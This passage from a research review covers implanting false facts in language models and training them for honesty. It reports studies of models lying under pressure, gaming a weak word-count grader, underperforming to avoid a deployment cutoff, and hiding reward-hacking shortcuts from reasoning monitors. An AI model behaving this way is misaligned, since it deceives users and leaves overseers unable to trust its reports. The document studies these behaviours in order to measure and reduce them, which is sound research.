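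Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Greater variety barely affected models' answers to direct questions, but it made them use the fact being taught much more in related tasks. A test with only direct questions would have largely missed this difference.

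The size of the weight change is a poor guide to how deeply a model holds a belief. With ten passes through the documents, SDF worked well even when training could add only a rank-one matrix to each weight matrix, the same form of change that ROME makes to one matrix. Editing therefore probably doesn't give shallow results because rank-one changes are too simple to hold a well-integrated fact.

### What probes found

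Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, then applied them to statements about the implanted facts. After SDF, the probes mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Egregious facts were again the main exceptions.

Prompting had much the same effect, although it doesn't change the weights. A truth probe's output can therefore flip because of something in the prompt. The output shows only how the model represents a statement in that context, so it can't show on its own that the weights store a new fact.

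In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any linear direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

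The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. After synthetic document finetuning (SDF), it missed all the falsehoods about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. The falsehoods it missed are the best candidates for ones the model represents in the same way as true facts.

Detecting a claim with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe responded partly to how normal or surprising a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe could have detected the claim from that difference even if the model represented the claim as true.

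Training on one subject can also leave broader traces in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after such training, including 20 models with implanted false facts. The change in activations on the first few words of unrelated web text revealed the subject of the training. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces but sometimes weakened what the model learned. Slocum and colleagues did mix in web text, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about treating SDF as representative of broader post-training.

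Training a model on false facts might also blur its general distinction between truth and falsehood. In a small, informal experiment with Llama 3 models, training on three egregious falsehoods narrowed the gap between the average probe scores for true and false statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. It stayed narrower even when the experimenter fitted new probes, so a shift in the truthfulness direction alone would not explain the change.

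Two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but a set of mathematics problems cut it to 0.75. The falsehoods may therefore matter less than the shift to an unusual kind of text. The test also used only 40 statements. In the same model, probe scores for the implanted claims rose for all three falsehoods, but scores for related claims clearly rose for only one.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found similar damage with a different test. They asked versions of Qwen3-8B whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Versions trained by SDF on a single false fact became worse at telling the difference, although their scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed.

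### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

A model that fails to state a new fact may still have stored it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) showed this with small models and invented countries. One copy of Pythia-410M first learned 1,000 capitals only from statements such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same capitals from statements and four other forms, including "Capital of A: B." and a question with its answer. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

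The table shows the percentage of new capitals that each copy produced exactly. Only the first of these requests appeared in either stage.

| Request | Statements only in first stage | Five forms in first stage |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
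| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Both copies had learned the new facts about equally well, so the difference must have come from what they learned before those facts appeared. The first copy still scored zero on the last request even when trained four times as long on the new capitals. Mostly the form of the request carried over from the first stage, since learning currencies there worked almost as well as learning capitals, and even learning capitals paired with the wrong countries helped a lot.

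Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the activations at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. For the first copy, replacing the context state of the failing "- Capital of X:" request with the one from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A context state from a question about a different country raised accuracy almost as much, to 95.1%, so the swap was not just supplying the answer.

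The researchers then trained the model on the same statements while shifting its context state towards that of another form of request. After training, with no further intervention, accuracy on the prompt "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after training with a random shift. The conditions under which a model learns a fact can therefore determine which questions later retrieve it.

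This is unusually clean evidence that storage and recall are separate, since both copies had learned the same facts in the same way. It also helps explain why reinforcement learning on some facts improves answers about others, because a way of retrieving answers can carry over to facts that weren't used to teach it. But these are small models trained on tidy, invented facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer 60% of the "- Capital of X:" requests without any intervention, so models with broader pre-training probably fail less completely.

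### Memorized facts that reasoning does not use

A model that can retrieve a fact through many kinds of request may still be unable to reason with it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts that the models rarely knew beforehand. For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and was then asked which drug targets proteins expressed in embryos.

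The models answered nearly all the single questions but few of the combined ones. Dai and colleagues tested whether the models had the necessary information but in the wrong layers. They copied a model's activations for the subject of the question, such as "embryo", from one layer into another and let the model continue from there. This adds no outside information. The table shows accuracy (%).

| Model and subject area | Single facts | Combined question | The same, with activations moved |
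|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, biomedical | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 98.2 | 6.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | 97.5 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

The proposed explanation is a mismatch between the layers where the model represents a new fact and the layers where it reasons. If "IGFBP3" becomes available only in a late layer, for instance, there may be too few layers left to look up the drug. Dai and colleagues repeated the test throughout training. Moving activations began to help at about the time a model memorized the facts, and with further training it worked for more pairs of layers. In successful cases, the model eventually didn't need its activations moved. In others, the process stopped early, probably because the model already answered the training questions correctly and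 had little left to learn from them.

The last column is an upper bound because the researchers used the right answers to choose the most effective layers. Trying hundreds of layer pairs will produce some successes by chance, although they report that the gains were well above those from generic disturbances. A training method based on the same idea is a fairer test because it fixes one pair of layers in advance. It trains the earlier layer's representation of the subject to match the later one's. This improved answers to combined questions in all four models tested and nearly doubled accuracy in Qwen2.5, with no intervention at test time. Misplaced representations therefore seem to be part of the problem, but even with the best move, the models in the table still got about 50% to 78% of the combined questions wrong.

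SDF models did use implanted facts in estimates that took several steps. The training text probably explains part of the difference. Dai and colleagues trained on bare questions and answers, which don't train a model to connect one fact with another. SDF documents present a fact in many settings and may state some of its consequences.

### When a changed answer indicates changed knowledge

A model can also act as if it deeply believes a fact that its weights don't store. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before each document stating the relevant fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 other facts.

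When answering questions about consequences or making estimates, this model used most kinds of new fact nearly as often as models trained by SDF on that particular fact. Its activations looked similar too. Sutradhar and Roger translated them into words with a tool called a Jacobian lens and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" came up no more than they did for true facts. But when a user pushed back, the model gave up the fact more readily than SDF models did, and nothing would lead it to assert the fact without the tag.

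So generality and internal readings can't establish storage by themselves, and the tests must be run without the fact in the prompt. Each test rules out a different alternative explanation. Indirect requests can expose a memorized phrase, and challenges can expose an answer that the model gives only because the prompt favours it. Using the fact in reasoning requires more than a link between a name and an answer, and a change in probe readings counts against the model merely asserting something it represents as false. A new answer to the original question could come from any of these alternatives, but a claim that fails all the tests before training and passes them afterward very likely reflects changed knowledge.

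A failure is harder to interpret, since a model may store a fact that a particular request or line of reasoning doesn't reach.

The tests also become less trustworthy if developers train on them. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to stop their model from citing the tag. This raised the model's apparent belief on several tests, but they warn that it makes the measure harder to trust. Factuality training that rewards consistent answers to reworded questions would also make rewording a weaker test.

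For a full check on the invented engineer Edda Voss, researchers would ask the model where she was born and which engineers came from Halvik. They would have it work out which region's archives should hold her birth record, and see whether it kept its answer about her birthplace when a user insisted on Tarnby. As with the completion test, they would also need to run these checks before training.

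## Training for honesty when the grader checks only truth

A model that has stored Edda Voss's birthplace may still name another town, for instance because a user insists on it. An assertion is honest if it matches what the model represents as true, and accurate if it matches the world. Factuality training usually rewards only accuracy, because checking an answer against a key is much easier than checking it against the model's internal state.

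Researchers define honesty in different ways, and *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collects several of their definitions. Under one, a model is honest if it never states what it doesn't believe. Under another, it must be able to express everything its internal states represent. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would meet the first definition but not the second. The survey's own definition requires a model both to recognize what it does and doesn't know (self-knowledge) and to express what it knows faithfully.

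### Four combinations

Suppose again that the right answer is Halvik.

| Represents as true | States | Honest | Accurate | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halvik | Halvik | Yes | Yes | The model recalls the fact and states it |
| Tarnby | Tarnby | Yes | No | It learned the wrong town from a faulty web page |
| Halvik | Tarnby | No | No | It gives way to a user who insists on Tarnby |
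| Tarnby | Halvik | No | Yes | It gives way to a user who happens to be right |

Let S be the model's statement, B what it represents as true, and T the truth. The two possible rewards are then

accuracy reward = 1 if S = T, otherwise 0

honesty reward = 1 if S = B, otherwise 0

B does not appear in the accuracy reward, so "Halvik" earns full marks whichever town the model represents as true.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions about where minor engineers were born. When it gives the birthplace it represents as true, it is right 40 times. If it instead named the largest town in each engineer's region, it would be right 50 times. Switching would raise its average accuracy reward from 0.40 to 0.50, so training favours the switch. But the two methods pick the same town on only 30 questions, so on the other 70 the model would state a town that it did not represent as the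 birthplace.

The model's beliefs might change as well. If it came to represent the largest town as the most likely birthplace, its answers would match its beliefs again, but it would still be stating as fact something that is wrong half the time, and it would earn no reward for admitting that. Supervised training on unfamiliar facts has a similar flaw, because the labels are true but the model has no stored knowledge to support them.

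### Measuring honesty separately

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that compares a model's statements with its own beliefs. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. An invented example would be a request for a press release on behalf of a politician who has promised that poverty is below 5%.
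2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as its belief.
3. Another language model works out which version of the proposition each response supports, and software compares the results.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to invent statistics, and to stand by a falsehood the model has just produced. One kind needs no neutral questions because the prompt supplies the true facts.

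A response counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and clearly contradicts it. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. The honesty score is 1 minus this share, so evasive answers count as honest. No model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief at least 27% of the time. These models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to how current ones behave.

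The labels are reasonably reliable. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic labels 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

### Larger models know more but don't lie less

Ren and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty in 27 models. They defined accuracy as how well a model's beliefs, rather than its statements, match the truth. The rank correlation with the amount of computation used in training was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, so models trained with more computation tended to have more true beliefs but tell more lies.

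The negative correlation may overstate the problem, because a model without a consistent belief can't lie on this test, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has beliefs about 50% of the propositions and a large one has beliefs about 90%, and each lies on 40% of the propositions it has beliefs about. The small model's lie rate is 20% and the large model's is 36%, though they are equally willing to lie. The result is still good evidence that models don't become more honest as they know more.

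MASK would not detect the kind of dishonesty in the engineers example. It treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief, but training on an answer key changes those answers too. The model would name the largest town with or without pressure, so MASK would count it as honest. Detecting the mismatch would require a measure of belief that doesn't rely on the model's answers, such as a probe, although ordinary truth probes work poorly when a model gives in to a user.

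Ren and colleagues tried two remedies for lying on Llama-2 models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 for the 13-billion one. Separately, they fine-tuned the models to shift their activations in the direction that separates prompts asking for honesty from prompts asking for dishonesty, which raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. So training can reduce lying without checking facts, though some of the gain could be evasion, which also raises the score.

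### A separate reward for confessing

Another approach leaves the grading of the answer unchanged and adds a second output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty. The confession's score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, or vice versa.

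Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this should lead the model to get more reward for admitting a trick than for denying it. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the grader, so tricking the grader gets more reward on average. If the model then denied the trick, it might fool the confession's grader half the time. An honest admission is easy to verify and might convince that grader 90% of the time (the 90% is invented). The average reward would then be 0.9 for admitting the trick and 0.5 for denying it.

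The rewards must be kept separate. If admitting the trick also lost the model the reward of 1 that the trick had earned, the model would receive a total of 0.9 for admitting it and 1.5 for denying it.

An experiment with a weak grader supports this argument. OpenAI trained a model to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and a grader that was bad at counting scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of the failures in them.

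Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what share of the misbehaviour went unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the answer had been fine, but when it hadn't, the trained model was more likely to report a definite failure instead of being unsure whether one had occurred. Confessions seemed to get worse on only one test, which gave the model a motive to underperform because a score above 50% would stop its deployment. In most of the apparent failures on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't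 admit doing so to stay under the limit.

There is no sign that the answers became more honest. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it, and in the word-count experiment the answers got worse while the confessions improved. The same weights produce both outputs, so honesty could spread from the confessions to the answers, but the reward for the answer doesn't encourage it.

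Confessions are also of limited use for factual questions. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realizing that it had made a mistake. A model that represents Tarnby as Edda Voss's birthplace therefore has nothing to confess. It could confess to guessing, which would help the user, but a grader can't verify a guess as easily as a false word count, because the text contains the words to count but no sign of whether the model guessed "Tarnby".

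### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In confession training, a model loses no reward for admitting misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally did the opposite. A penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward by discussing reward hacking there.

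*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

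If the last two measures cover the same events, for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run only by the model's reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced disclosure, but the extra shortcuts could be due to ordinary reward hacking rather than the penalty.

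Factuality training is meant to reduce false statements themselves, whereas talk of shortcuts is only evidence of the behaviour Google wanted to reduce. If a model stops telling users that Edda Voss was born in Tarnby, they are better off even if it still represents that claim as true.

The closer parallel is a grader that marks down "I'm not sure", which can train the model to drop the phrase without making it any more reliable. This would be harder to detect than Google's case, because researchers can inspect a program for shortcuts but can't tell from a confident answer whether the model was uncertain.

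### Choices in designing the training

The most direct way to discourage unsupported answers is to match the labels to what the model knows. Li and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use the same set of "known" questions for every model, for example by treating anything on Wikipedia as known. A model may not have retained all the Wikipedia text it saw, so some questions labelled "known" may require facts it lacks. Gekhman and colleagues instead sorted questions by the model's own sampled answers, then relabelled the unknown ones "I don't know".

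Training a model to say "I don't know" whenever its answer is wrong can teach it to misreport its beliefs. A model that consistently gives the wrong answer "Tarnby" would learn to say this even though it represents "Tarnby" as true. Developers could identify such cases by checking whether the model's wrong answers agree with each other. They should train the model to abstain only if its wrong answers vary. If it keeps giving the same one, they should teach it the right fact, which probably takes many varied documents.

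The training method matters as well as the labels. Shi and colleagues tried several ways to restore a model's admissions of ignorance after fine-tuning it on a task. The table gives the average refusal gap, which is how much more often the model declined unanswerable questions than answerable ones. ORPO combines supervised and preference training in one loss.

| Honesty training | Gap after HotpotQA | Gap after medical questions | HotpotQA accuracy (%) |
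|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 34.6 | 30.7 |
| Supervised | 33.4 | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| DPO | 37.4 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| ORPO | 39.9 | 44.0 | 29.6 |

Only ORPO clearly widened the gap in both cases, and it lowered task accuracy by about one point. Supervised training did worst on both measures. Comparing the preferred reply with a rejected one may teach a model when to decline, while supervised examples mostly teach it to decline more often. But all these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

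**Credit for abstention** gives the model a partial reward for declining to answer. In the engineers example, suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.3. Naming the largest town now scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average and stating the model's own belief scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model does best by abstaining, even though the grader still checks only truth. There is strong evidence that such rewards reduce false statements, but models can also learn to decline questions they could answer, and later fine-tuning on a task can undo the abstention.

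Training a model on its own samples keeps it close to claims it can already make, and in the recall experiments this worked far better than training on reference answers. This training doesn't ensure honesty, because the samples include lucky guesses, which RL rewards most when they are rare. Filtering the samples with a probe may remove some of these guesses, but it also keeps false claims that the model represents as true.

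**Probe checks before and after training** are the only one of these measures that tests for the mismatch directly. Developers could fit a truth probe before training and apply it to the model's answers afterwards, then fit a new probe in case training has moved the signal. If both probes classified a growing number of correct answers as false, that would suggest the model was learning to assert things it doesn't represent as true. This may be feasible because the probes that Shi and colleagues fitted before fine-tuning still worked afterwards, even when training updated all the weights. But those probes detected strange questions, not missing facts. The check also needs probes that weren't used in training.

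### What users need

Training for honesty may seem misplaced to someone who only wants the right answer. A nurse who asks about a dose needs the correct one, and a model that honestly reports a false belief could do harm. Truth is also easier to check than belief, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Rewarding only right answers also produced the large gains in recall on questions absent from the training data.

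That is a strong case for grading truth wherever a grader can check it. The case is weaker for questions that no grader has checked, where users have to rely on the model's expressed uncertainty to know which answers are doubtful.

Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and states every answer with equal confidence. Model B answers only 75 correctly but marks 25 answers as doubtful, including 20 of its 25 errors. A user who can't check anything is better off with A. A user with time to look up 25 answers would correct all 20 marked errors from B and end up with 95 right answers. With A, the same user would have to check 25 answers at random, would find about five errors, and would end up with about 85 right answers.
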